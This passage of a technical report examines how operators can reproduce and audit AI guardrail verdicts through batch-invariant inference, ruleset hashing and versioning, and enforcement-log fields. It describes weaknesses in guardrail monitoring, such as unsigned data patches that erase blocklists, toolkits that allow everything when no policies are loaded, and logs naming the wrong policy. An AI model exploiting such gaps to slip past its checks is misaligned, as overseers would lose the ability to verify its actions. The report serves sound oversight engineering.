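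They fixed this by making the model batch-invariant, so that its output for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. They rewrote the GPU programs, known as kernels, for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, a normalising step, and attention, which combines information from different parts of the text. Each kernel now adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, they cut a long text into pieces of a fixed length, instead of choosing the length to keep the GPU busy. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

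Deterministic inference is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. On one GPU with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary a lot. Hatta puts it at about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving models, and Suzuki measured 18% with eight requests arriving at a time. Kasa and colleagues found almost no slowdown for single requests, but 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual delay in large batches. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the running time of several models on an older GPU. An operator would have to measure the slowdown on its own guardrail.

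Batch invariance also doesn't remove every source of variation. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model, processing one prompt at a time on an H100 GPU, produced two different texts in four runs of the same prompt in one setup. The cause was the default attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and repeated runs matched exactly once the researchers disabled it. Some standard kernels can therefore give different outputs in identical runs, contrary to He and colleagues' general account.

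Suzuki found another exception in the scheduler, the part of the software that decides which pieces of text to process at each step. Suzuki ran eight cases at a time with batch-invariant kernels and lowered the limit on tokens per step from 16,600 to 4,096. The full output changed for 114 of 776 cases in one run and 122 in another, although only 6 and 8 labels changed. Lowering the limit changed nothing when the software handled one case at a time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that fixing the shape of the batch doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because scheduling, precision and software versions can still alter the arithmetic. The archive should include the scheduler's settings.

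### Which verdicts can flip

These differences are usually tiny, so they matter most for scores close to the threshold. If a guardrail blocks at 0.50, a message scoring 0.4999 passes, but a rise of 0.0001 would block it. A message scoring 0.93 would pass only if its score fell by more than 0.43.

The formula that turned the toy classifier's total into a score s widens this gap. A small change δ in the total changes the score by approximately

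Δs ≈ s(1 − s) · δ

A small change δ in the total moves a score of 0.4999 by about 0.25δ and a score of 0.93 by only 0.065δ. If rounding raised the total by 0.01, the message at 0.4999 would score about 0.502 and the guardrail would block it. If rounding lowered the total by 0.01, the message at 0.93 would still score above 0.929. Its total would have to fall by 2.59 to bring its score down to 0.50.

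In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four open language models on four types of chip. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

If d is the most that serving conditions can change a score, a verdict cannot flip when

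|s − t| > d

where t is the threshold. Kasa and colleagues prove an equivalent rule for classifiers that choose the most probable label. The hard part is finding d. The largest change they saw under 16-bit precision, 56.7 percentage points, would take a score of 0.93 well below 0.50. That was the most extreme of a great many comparisons, so rounding is very unlikely to flip a score of 0.93, but it could. To rule it out, an operator would have to measure d for its own classifier.

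*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices that a small language model made both alone and in a batch of 32. Of these, 62 changed, all among the 4.3% of choices where the model's top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

The number of flips depended on the number format. Over the same number of choices, there were 320 flips in bf16, 45 in fp16 (a 16-bit format that keeps more digits) and none in 32-bit precision. The 32-bit format needs roughly twice the memory and computation, but it may be the simplest fix for a small guard classifier because it doesn't require special kernels.

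In their tests, batching 512-token texts did not change the gap between the top two scores at any batch size. With 384-token texts, it changed the gap in more than half of the choices in batches of 8 and 16. An operator who tested only 512-token messages might therefore wrongly conclude that its guardrail was reproducible.

### How often batching changes a decision

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied how batching affects whether a chat model refuses a harmful request, a decision much like a guardrail's. In the first study, three small models answered the same prompts in batches of different sizes, at temperature zero. Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes of decision by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. The others were errors by the automated scoring, which could count a reworded refusal as a change. The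 corrected rate was about 0.16%. If a guardrail had the same rate, re-running 10,000 verdicts would change about 16 of them.

A larger study of 15 models found rates from 0.00% to 2.39%. These figures come from automated scoring alone, so the higher ones may be overestimates. The best predictor of which models' refusals changed most was how often batching changed a model's text at all, which an operator can measure without judging refusals. The type of safety training didn't predict which models' refusals changed most.

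Kadadekar also tested whether batch-invariant kernels would stop the flips, using 55 prompts whose results had changed in the first study. With standard vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 22 of the 55 labels flipped, either between the original result and the new run or between conditions. None flipped with vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Kadadekar picked these prompts for their instability, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic, but the drop to zero is good evidence that batching caused the flips. The evidence is limited because one person reviewed the 63 cases and the kernel test used three small models on one type of GPU.

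No one appears to have published a test of batch effects on a dedicated guard model such as Llama Guard. The text classifiers that Kasa and colleagues trained are probably the closest match for a guardrail that returns a single score. At 32-bit precision, changing the batch size flipped none of the classifiers' labels in 226,104 comparisons.

Verdicts seem to change more often when a guardrail uses a general language model as a judge. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents that relied partly on a language model's verdicts at temperature zero. When the researchers repeated the run, 11 of 200 verdicts changed. Seven of those also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, which suggests they were borderline cases. In Suzuki's test, labels changed on 5 of 70 prompts when ordinary kernels processed eight requests at a time. With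 batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs matched those from processing one request at a time.

A guardrail that writes out its reasoning before the verdict has more chances to diverge, because one changed token alters the text the model continues from. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model answer each of 256 maths questions both alone and in a batch of 32. The answers averaged about 119 tokens, and 53.8% of them differed somewhere between the two settings. Many such differences would leave a verdict unchanged, but an auditor comparing the written reasoning would often find a mismatch.

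### Checking only the close calls

If only near-ties can flip, recomputing every step with slow kernels is unnecessary. Chu and colleagues compared the tokens that five models chose when run in batches with those from a deterministic reference, and only 0.3% to 1.3% differed. Their method, MarginGate, runs the model at normal speed, measures the gap between the top two scores at each step, and recomputes the step deterministically if the gap is small. If the recomputed token differs, MarginGate substitutes it for the original and corrects what the model stored for that step, so that the error doesn't carry forward.

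With Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate recomputed 18.56% of steps and made every tested answer match the reference. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for LLM-42, an earlier method that checks every token. With Qwen2.5-14B, it recomputed 15.05% of steps and added 24%. The savings depend on how often a model has near-ties. A reasoning model needed checks on about half its steps, and MarginGate then took longer than LLM-42.

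The idea is easier to apply to a classifier that returns one score. The shop could run its guardrail at normal speed and recompute only the scores between 0.65 and 0.75, one at a time on a fixed setup. It would then use the recomputed score for the verdict. The padlock question's score of 0.71 would fall in that range. Kasa and colleagues tried a similar approach on their classifiers and caught all 44 flips in a held-out test while recomputing 22% of predictions.

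Another option is to keep the standard kernels and always give them batches of the same shape. In *BlockLock*'s tests, methods of this kind produced the same text every time once the unstable attention routine was disabled. With ordinary padded batching, pairs of runs agreed only 52.59% of the time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to eliminate token flips by training models to widen the gap between their top two scores. This reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. Training also produces new weights, so it can't help reproduce the verdicts of a version already in use.

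In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the default, because a single fixed answer hides the range of things a model might do and rare unsafe outputs appear only when testers sample many times. This is a good reason to test a model with repeated sampling before release, but it is less relevant to an auditor who wants to know what a guardrail computed for one message. They accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some audits.

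Methods that control the arithmetic have to be in use when the guardrail gives its original verdict. If the shop processed the padlock question in an ordinary batch in March, switching on batch-invariant kernels in September would give a stable score, but not necessarily the March score. The verdict would almost certainly be the same for a message far from the threshold, but for a close one the auditor would need to know the original batch conditions or accept a small numerical difference.

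### Old hardware, old software and hosted models

Archived weights can outlast the hardware they ran on. Suzuki notes that makers of medical devices must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, which may be longer than a given type of GPU remains available. Once that GPU is gone, an exact re-run may be impossible, and the operator has to rely on stored outputs. Suzuki recommends re-running old cases on the new hardware and listing which results change. For a guardrail, the best time to do this is while the old machine still works, because the operator can then tell whether a changed result comes from the new hardware or from a mistake in the archive.

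How many labels change depends on how the new hardware and numerical precision differ from the original. Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from a GPU at 32-bit precision to an ordinary processor with 8-bit integers. About 0.3% of labels changed for classifiers built on BERT, an older language model often used for such tasks. For the most sensitive design, an average of 5.6% of labels changed, and 39% changed in the worst case. Keeping the original precision would avoid some of these changes.

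Old software can fail even if every file survives. Operators often package a program and its libraries as a container image, which another computer can run without installing each part. But a container still depends on the host's operating system and GPU driver, and a new GPU may need a driver or libraries that the old program doesn't support. Suzuki therefore advises archiving the drivers as well. Support for deterministic serving is also uneven. Suzuki could not run one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, in batch-invariant mode. Operators can find such problems early by occasionally restoring an old version from the archive and checking its scores against the stored ones.

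Customers of a hosted model can do none of this, because the vendor also chooses the kernels, batches and hardware. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI lets customers set a random seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice system changes, but OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results. A changed fingerprint can explain why a re-run gave a different output, but the customer can't use it to restore the earlier system.

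Suzuki sent 70 prompts repeatedly to 14 commercial services over two days each, using the most repeatable settings each service accepted. Twelve of the services changed at least one label. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 4 prompts in a day through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's, so the model's name alone didn't determine how repeatable its labels were. One Gemini model gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between the days, under the same model name.

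To re-run verdicts from a hosted guardrail, an operator would need the vendor to agree in advance to keep each version, along with the software and hardware that served it. The operator could instead choose a guard model with downloadable weights, then serve and archive it themselves.

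## Hashing and versioning the ruleset

An operator with the old weights archived can recompute an old score, but also needs the ruleset to turn that score into a verdict. Rules are much easier to store than a model, since even a long ruleset is usually a few text files. Knowing which version applied to a given case is harder, because staff can edit the files at any time.

An operator can solve this by treating each version of the ruleset as a separate object that never changes, so any edit creates a new object. The operator writes the rules in a standard form, hashes them, stores them under that hash, and records when the version went live.

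### Canonical form

A file's hash can change even when the rules in it stay the same. Suppose one program saves a transfer rule as `{"limit": 500, "currency": "USD"}` and another saves it as `{"currency":"USD","limit":500}`. Both files set the same limit but have different hashes, so an auditor who compared only the hashes would think the rule had changed.

A canonical form avoids this by allowing only one way to write each ruleset. Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine, downloads its rules and data in packages called bundles. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the engine parses each data file, sorts the fields of every object alphabetically, and hashes the result, so spacing and field order don't affect the hash. It hashes rule files as raw bytes, which catches every change but can cause a false alarm when someone only adds a comment.

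The procedure works only if everyone follows it. In January 2022, a developer reported that the engine was rejecting the signatures on bundles its own tool had just signed (CristianJena (2022), in *Mutated manifest file prevents bundle loading*). The checking code sorted the fields of the manifest, a file that describes the bundle, but the signing code did not. The project fixed the bug within a week. Until then, CristianJena got the bundles to load by excluding the manifest from the check. But the manifest contains the revision, the version identifier the engine writes in its logs, so the workaround left that identifier unprotected.

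Files that the guardrail treats differently must also have different canonical forms. Sorting the fields of a JSON object is safe because their order has no meaning, but sorting a list of rules may change the guardrail's decisions. If an engine applies the first rule that matches, swapping the order of "allow transfers by managers" and "block transfers over $500" changes the verdict on a manager's $800 transfer. Hashing the raw bytes is safer if the order might matter.

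For a ruleset with many files, the operator can create a manifest like the one for the archived weights, sort it by file path and hash it. A change to any file then changes that one hash. The open-source project RuleHub attaches a hash of the manifest to the bundles it publishes (*OPA Bundle Artifact Format & Verification*).

The choice of hash function also matters because, with a weak one, a dishonest operator might prepare a strict and a lenient ruleset that share a hash. Open Policy Agent still accepts MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. The example in its documentation uses SHA-256, for which no such pair is publicly known.

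### A transfer blocked in March

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and a guardrail blocks any transfer above $500. On 12 March, the agent tries to send $800 and the guardrail blocks it. On 1 April, the company raises the limit to $1,000. Its list of rulesets now has two entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Hash | Label | Limit | Live from | Live until |
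|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3f9a | transfers-7 | $500 | 10 January, 09:00 | 1 April, 09:00 |
| c71e | transfers-8 | $1,000 | 1 April, 09:00 | still live |

In September, an auditor asks why the payment failed. The log entry for the block contains the hash 3f9a. The auditor fetches the ruleset stored under that hash, hashes it again to confirm that nobody has altered it, and runs the $800 request against it. The result is "block", as in the log. The current rules would allow the same request.

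Suppose the log had recorded only the label "transfers-7", and in April an employee had typed the new limit into the existing file without changing the label. The auditor would fetch "transfers-7", find a limit of $1,000, and conclude that the guardrail had blocked the payment by mistake. A hash in the log would have revealed the edit, because the altered file would no longer match 3f9a. But the old limit can't be recovered from a hash, so the operator also has to store every version.

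Labels are still useful. It is obvious that transfers-8 came after transfers-7, whereas hashes have no order. An operator can easily record both.

Open Policy Agent lets the publisher choose any text as the revision. The documentation's sample manifest uses a commit hash from Git, a version-control system. The revision in the sample log entry in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* decodes to the name "sys/catalog" and the number 4071. CristianJena's revision, 1642085539338, is a time in January 2022 in milliseconds. Only the Git hash depends on file contents, and it identifies the source files rather than the finished bundle. An operator who wants the log to identify the exact rules could use a hash of the bundle's rule and data files as the revision.

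The dates in the company's list are not precise enough to identify the rules behind every verdict. Copies of Open Policy Agent on different servers check for new bundles separately, every 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example, so they switch at slightly different times. If a new bundle fails its signature check, the engine keeps using the old one and reports the failure. An engine that restarts while it can't reach the bundle server can load the last bundle it saved to disk, if the operator has enabled this. An $800 transfer at five seconds past nine on 1 April could therefore be checked against either limit. The auditor needs the version recorded with that verdict to know which one applied.

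The auditor also has to check that the old bundle hasn't been altered before running it. Open Policy Agent's command-line tools for evaluating and testing rules don't verify bundle signatures, so they would run an altered bundle without warning.

### The engine, the libraries and the data

The same rules can give different results in another version of the engine. Open Policy Agent's rule language has an older and a newer syntax, and a bundle can declare which one it uses. Without a declaration, the current engine uses the newer syntax unless the operator starts it with a compatibility setting. An old bundle might therefore fail to load on a new engine even though its hash still matches. The engine's logs include its version number, so the auditor can see which release to install.

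A bug in the engine can also change how it applies unchanged rules. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system that classifies the company's data to determine what privacy controls should protect. The system tries fixed rules first, then a language model. In one deployment, a bug in the handling of hidden fields made some rules fail to match, and the system silently sent those cases to the language model. Fixing the bug immediately increased the share of cases decided by rules. Re-running an old case on the repaired engine could therefore apply a rule where the original decision came from the language model, even though the rules are the same.

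Rules often import shared definitions from a library or use data such as a list of approved suppliers. If the company removes a supplier from the list, payments to that supplier might start to fail without any edit to the rules. Styra's *Bundle Registry* creates a new bundle whenever a rule, an imported library or a data source changes. However, the registry keeps only a set number of old bundles. If the data changed every hour and the limit were 100, the registry would keep each bundle for only about four days.

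Open Policy Agent can also update its data with small patches instead of full bundles. It can't verify signatures on these patches and doesn't save them to disk. A patch with an empty list of changes deletes all the data in the engine's memory. If that data were a list of blocked accounts, a rule that relies on it to block them would then let them all through. The engine might later restart from the last full bundle, leaving no local copy of the data it used for those decisions. An operator who uses patches should archive each one and give it a new revision, which the format allows.

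Some rules call an outside service while the engine evaluates them. A rule with a dollar limit might look up an exchange rate for a payment in euros, and the rate will have changed by September. Open Policy Agent can store the results of such calls in the log for later replay. But if a log entry becomes too large to upload, the engine drops those results and sends the rest. The auditor would then have the right rules and request, but not the exchange rate. It is safer to fetch the rate beforehand and pass it to the engine as part of the logged input.

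### The argument for deterministic rules

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that the functions that apply an organisation's policies to its agents must be deterministic, because nobody could verify the audit log or guarantee compliance if the same inputs could produce different results. Each function returns the probability that a proposed action would break the policy.

If the log records a block but the auditor's re-run returns "allow", the mismatch proves a fault in the log, the archive or the system, provided that the policy function is deterministic and the records are complete. The mismatch may not indicate a fault if the function can return different verdicts for the same input. Only the guardrail has to be deterministic. An agent may take different steps each time it attempts a task and receive different verdicts as a result.

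The argument is convincing for a single disputed verdict. An audit of many verdicts can tolerate some variation if the operator has measured it. If identical re-runs normally change 0.2% of verdicts, and an auditor finds that 5% of old verdicts don't match, normal variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Determinism also helps only if the log contains every input. One of the paper's example policies blocks agents outside permitted hours. The paper lists the agent's identity as the policy's only input, but the result also depends on the time of the request, so that has to be an input too. If the guardrail blocked an agent at 3 a.m. and an auditor re-ran the check at noon using the current time, the agent would pass.

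The way the paper combines policies shows why the hash should cover the whole ruleset. If the individual policies return probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the combined score is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.60 blocks the action. If the operator later deletes three of the ten, the score falls to 0.52 and the same action passes. An auditor who had kept only some of the policies would get the wrong result.

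The threshold and each policy's mode belong in the hashed ruleset for the same reason. The paper recommends first running a new policy in a flag-only mode, in which the system logs the result without acting on it. The same policy text could therefore block an action in April that it had only flagged in March.

### Rules and meaning

Fixed rules work well for amounts, dates and permissions, but many guardrails have to judge what something means. Meta gives the example of a data field called "age", which in one system holds a person's age, which needs protection, and in another holds the number of seconds before a stored file expires. A rule that matched only the name would treat both as personal data. Showing the language model where the field came from and how the code used it reliably fixed this error, while rewriting the prompt did not.

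In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) built a control layer for agents that manage cloud servers and tested it with 2,500 unsafe requests in a simulation. Fixed rules blocked 2,325. The other 175 satisfied the rules but gave reasons that contradicted the system's own data. For example, a request might give overheating as the reason for an emergency shutdown when the temperature readings were normal. A further check compared the stated reasons with the data and rejected all 175. He and Yu assume that this check is deterministic, but they don't explain how it interprets a reason written in ordinary language.

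Many rules also take a learned classifier's score as an input. The hardware shop's rule, for example, compares a score with 0.70. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* has a policy against data leaks that divides the highest sensitivity level of the data an agent has read by the top level of the scale. If the highest level the agent has read is 3 and the scale goes up to 4, any attempt to send data outside the company scores 0.75. The division is deterministic, but a person or a classifier had to assign the level. If a classifier had wrongly given a customer file level 0, re-running the policy with the stored level would repeat the mistake.

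An auditor can check such a verdict in two parts. They can run the old rules on the recorded score to see whether the guardrail applied the right threshold. To check whether the classifier produced that score, they also need the old weights and serving stack. An operator who kept only the ruleset could still support the first check, which would catch mistakes such as a wrong setting on one server.

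The paper's requirement doesn't rule out learned classifiers, because a classifier with frozen weights and fixed arithmetic is also a deterministic function. However, an auditor can't read it the way they can read a rule in code.

Meta tries to get the benefits of both by turning the language model's repeated judgements into rules. The system proposes a simple rule if at least two examples match it and at least 80% of them have the same label. A rule that combines several conditions needs ten examples and 95% agreement. Before promoting a rule, Meta tests it on examples with human-reviewed labels and then runs it on live traffic without acting on its results. A person must also approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. One broad new rule decided more cases automatically but missed more data of one sensitive type. Meta noticed this during the trial run and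 narrowed the rule.

Fixed rules now decide about 85% of Meta's cases, within a few milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, taking seconds and roughly 400 times as much computing power per case. For each decision, the system returns a category, a confidence score, the rule that matched (if any), a trace of the evidence, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. Published versions never change. A pointer indicates which version is live, and the system moves it only if it still points to the version the publisher expected to replace, so one update can't silently overwrite another.

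Meta's published list doesn't include the language model's version. This makes no difference when a rule decides the case, because an auditor can re-run the rule. When the language model decides, the prompt version identifies the instructions it received but not the weights it used.

Meta reports that in one review it used the stored trace and versions to reconstruct why a piece of data had received its label, without rerunning the language model. It doesn't say whether a rule or the model had made the decision. The team could have recomputed a rule's result, but could only have looked up the model's recorded answer and reasons. Those records are useful for an investigation but don't confirm that the model would give the same answer again.

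### The replay of 7,500 actions

He and Yu also ran a replay test. In their simulation, the control layer approved and carried out all 7,500 harmless requests. A separate script then reconstructed each action from the log, and all of them matched. This is good evidence that, shortly after the event, the system had kept enough information to work out what each approved request had done.

The test left out all 2,500 blocked requests. This is a significant gap because a faulty replay that approved everything would still have been right in all 7,500 cases. Each log entry also contains the original decision and the action taken. A replay has to recompute both without using these stored answers, or it is only a lookup. He and Yu say the script reconstructed the logic but don't describe how it kept the stored answers out of the calculation.

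He and Yu don't report changing any rules during the test, so the test doesn't show that the system can find an old ruleset after an update. Their definition of a log entry has no field for the policy version, and it includes only a hash of the context, such as the server readings at the time, rather than the context itself. They say the log preserved the context, though, so the prototype may store more than the definition includes.

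To hide sensitive details from the language model, the system replaces real server names with temporary ones such as "Node-A7x" and keeps the list of matching names in memory. If the operator didn't save that list, an auditor replaying a request months later couldn't translate it into an action on a real server. A more demanding test would change a rule partway through, restart the system, and replay both approved and blocked requests. The test of the Quipu database included a rule change, but on a much smaller scale.

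### Numbered versions in Amazon Bedrock

Customers of a hosted guardrail service may be able to freeze their own settings but not the models behind them. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, lets customers edit a working draft of a guardrail and save numbered versions of it. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot of the guardrail at a point in time. The settings include the filter strength for each type of harm and a list of forbidden topics. For each topic, the customer provides a name, a plain-language description and up to five optional example prompts.

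An application can refer to a guardrail by version number or as "DRAFT", according to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*. A log that contains only "DRAFT" doesn't identify the settings used, because the customer can edit the draft at any time. An auditor who omits the version number from a request could also retrieve the wrong settings, because AWS returns the draft by default (*View information about guardrail versions*).

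Old versions may also disappear. Pulumi, a tool for managing AWS services through code, has a setting that keeps a guardrail's old version when it deploys a new one, but the setting is off by default. A company that left it off could lose the March version as soon as it deployed the April one.

Even a numbered version may not be enough for a re-run. A learned model decides whether a message falls under a forbidden topic, and AWS describes a version as a snapshot of the customer's configuration, which leaves open whether that model stays the same. AWS does improve its detection over time. For example, it introduced a Standard tier with enhanced versions of content filters and denied topics (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). A customer who needs to reproduce old verdicts should therefore ask AWS whether it also freezes the models behind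 each version.

The customer can also test this by sending the same borderline messages to an old version every month. If many verdicts changed at once, AWS probably changed the model, although the serving stack might also have caused the differences. Unchanged verdicts would suggest that the model was the same but would not prove it.

### Policies in plain language

For guard models that read a plain-language policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, a hash of the policy identifies its exact wording but not how the model will interpret it. A rules engine enforces a coded 30-day storage limit by comparing two numbers, but when the limit is in a plain-language policy, the model's weights determine whether it takes the limit into account and applies it correctly.

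In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model of this kind follows changes to its policy. Their classifier has about 2 billion weights and returns labels without writing out its reasoning. They froze the weights and edited five types of rule, including rules on who may receive a document and where a company may store data. The test had 30 cases in which the edit should have changed the verdict and 30 in which it should not have.

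The classifier has two outputs, which often disagreed after the edits. The output that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" was right under both the old and the new rule in 21 of the 30 cases that should have changed, and in all 30 that should have stayed the same. The output that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" was right in all 30 cases that should have changed, but in only 24 of the 30 that should have stayed the same.

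The storage rule caused the most trouble. When Hu and colleagues shortened the limit from 90 days to 30, the first output still returned "compliant" for all six cases that now broke the rule. The second output correctly changed to "unsafe" for those six, but it also marked six cases of 14-day storage as unsafe, although both versions of the rule allowed them. If an operator relied on the first output, its log could contain the correct hash of the 30-day policy next to a verdict that did not reflect the new limit, and a re-run with the same weights would give the same wrong verdict.

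The order of the categories also affected the results. The classifier chose the right category in 23 of 24 test cases, but in only 18 when Hu and colleagues reversed the list. Sorting the categories before hashing would give both lists the same hash, even though the classifier treats them differently. The operator of a policy-reading model should therefore hash the exact text the model receives, including its order and punctuation.

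The classifier did even worse when Hu and colleagues split some categories into more specific ones, failing all four cases that depended on the new distinctions. For example, it should have changed its label for reading a file of passwords from "credential access" to "password file access", but it labelled the action as harmless. These tests were small and used one model on cases the researchers had constructed. A larger model that reasons before answering, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, might follow such edits better.

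Jev-Guard also shows how an operator could log the hash of the wrong policy. It selects a specialised policy to diagnose each action, but a separate check decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person. That check uses a default policy and the limits of the agent's authority, and does not use the specialised policy or the diagnosis. If the log paired the decision with the hash of the specialised policy, an auditor would retrieve a policy that had no effect on the decision.

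An operator who uses a policy-reading model therefore has to identify the model's weights and prompt template along with the policy text. The operator can also store test cases with each policy version, including cases just inside and just outside every limit, and run them before the new wording goes live. Exact conditions are better written in code. For the storage rule, the model could judge whether a file contains personal data, and a line of code could compare the number of days with 30.

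## What the enforcement log must record

The enforcement log must record which archived weights and stored ruleset produced each verdict, and what the guardrail was judging. An auditor can't tell this from the weights and ruleset alone. The invented entry below, for the hardware shop's padlock question, shows each field with the check that becomes impossible if it is missing.

| Field | Sample value | What an auditor can't do without it |
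|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:06:31 UTC | Apply rules that depend on the date or hour |
| Case identifier | msg-48213 | Match a complaint to its entry |
| Input | Pointer to the stored message, hash 91d0 | Re-run the guardrail at all |
| Context | Pointer to the two earlier turns and the customer's count of flagged messages, hash e27b | Re-run a verdict that depended on them |
| Ruleset hash | 5c08 | Choose the right rules and confirm that nobody has edited them |
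| Weights hash | b3f1 | Choose the right classifier |
| Serving stack | Manifest 77ae, batch of 16 | Explain a small difference in the score |
| Raw score | 0.71095 for illicit advice | Check the classifier separately from the rule |
| Threshold | 0.70 | Notice a server that used the wrong setting |
| Matched rule | block-illicit-advice | Tell why the guardrail blocked the message |
| Verdict | Block | Compare the re-run with the original decision |
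| Action taken | Chatbot showed a refusal | Confirm that the chatbot obeyed the verdict |
| Human override | None | Separate the guardrail's verdict from a staff member's decision |

The entry must record the threshold the server applied, even though the auditor can also read a threshold in the ruleset. If ruleset 5c08 contains 0.70 and the entry contains 0.75, the server was running with a different setting from the approved one, which the auditor could not detect from the ruleset alone.

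The matched rule and the ruleset hash help explain "allow" verdicts as well as blocks. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks the actions of AI agents. According to the company's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, if a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". A log entry that recorded only "allow" would look the same whether a rule had permitted the action or no rules were loaded.

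According to the same document, the toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. An investigator who wants to know whether a payment went out would also need the bank's record.

### Scores and outside answers

Suppose the shop's log contained only the verdict "block". In September an auditor loads the wrong classifier, re-runs the padlock question and gets a score of 0.93. The verdict is again "block", so the re-run appears to succeed. If the log also contained the original score of 0.71095, the auditor would see that the scores didn't match.

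Comparing only the verdicts can also make a small difference in score look like a serious fault. If another message originally scored 0.7001 and now scores 0.6998, the verdict changes from "block" to "allow", but the scores differ by only 0.0003, which could easily come from rounding in the serving stack. A log that rounded scores to two decimal places would be little help, since both would become 0.70.

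The operator must also store the answers a guardrail gets from other systems, such as an exchange rate or a score from a hosted classifier. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a tool that does this for whole agent runs. A proxy between the agent and the network records every outside response, then serves those responses to the agent during replay with the network switched off. All 250 test replays, across five workloads, reproduced the original run.

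This method tests only the code that used the answers. If the shop used a hosted classifier, the proxy would return the recorded score of 0.71095 and the shop's own code would compare it with 0.70 again, without re-running the classifier.

### Published log formats

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that checks the actions an AI agent proposes in a hospital, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility. The layer approves the action, asks for a revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. The record of each decision includes the policy versions and the layer's image digest, which is a hash of its packaged software. An auditor can therefore identify the exact software that made the decision and the rules it applied.

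An image digest would also identify a classifier's weights if the operator had packaged them with the software. It would not identify a model that the software called over the network, so the log would need a separate field for that model.

ClinGuard's ledger also includes a hash of the patient information available before the agent made its proposal. Adding a laboratory result that arrived at three o'clock to the record of a two o'clock decision would change the hash. The evidence for the design is still limited. Wu and colleagues present the image digest as a requirement for deployment, and their prototype has only run on synthetic and past patient data. No transaction in their bench tests reached approval, so the tests do not cover the record of an approved action.

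Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, offers a more general format. It has groups of fields for the inputs, the decision logic, links to other systems, the quality of the decision (for example, how confident the system was), human overrides and time. Only ten fields are compulsory in every record, and operators choose among three levels of detail:

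| Tier | Estimated size | Main contents | What an auditor can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Identifier, type of decision, output, time, whether a person overrode it | Lookup only |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Adds the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | Possibly a re-run, if the record has the original inputs and exact versions |
| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups of fields | A re-run, on the same conditions |

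Even a full record may not be enough to reproduce a decision. Solozobov recommends replacing personal data in the inputs with hashes, and customers' messages often contain personal data. An auditor could use a hash of the padlock question to confirm that a stored copy was genuine, but the classifier can't score a hash. The format also has a field for the model's identifier but none specifically for a hash of its weights, so an operator could use the weights hash as the identifier.

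Solozobov treats overrides more carefully. If a person reverses a decision, the record must include the original output, the new one and the time of the change. For automated decisions, it must also include who made the change and why. The main output field then contains the person's decision, so an auditor should compare a re-run with the original output. Information that arrives after the system has sealed a record goes into a new, linked record. If a shop employee looked at the padlock case an hour later and decided to answer the customer, the March entry would not change.

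According to its *ADR-0018*, Microsoft considered storing everything relevant to a decision in one document when the decision was made. It rejected this because every stage of the process would have had to report to the component that built the document. Its toolkit instead assembles a "Decision BOM", or bill of materials, when someone asks for it. Under Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, the software searches the audit log for events within five seconds of the decision, then retrieves the agent's trust score, the policy evaluations, the policies active at that time and the technical traces.

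This adds no work while the agent is running, but it depends on the other records being complete and correctly dated. If servers switch to a new policy a few seconds apart, a search by time could return a policy that a particular server had not yet loaded. The software also calculates a completeness score, which is the share of five required fields it filled. A score of 1.0 means it found a value for every field, but some of those values may be wrong.

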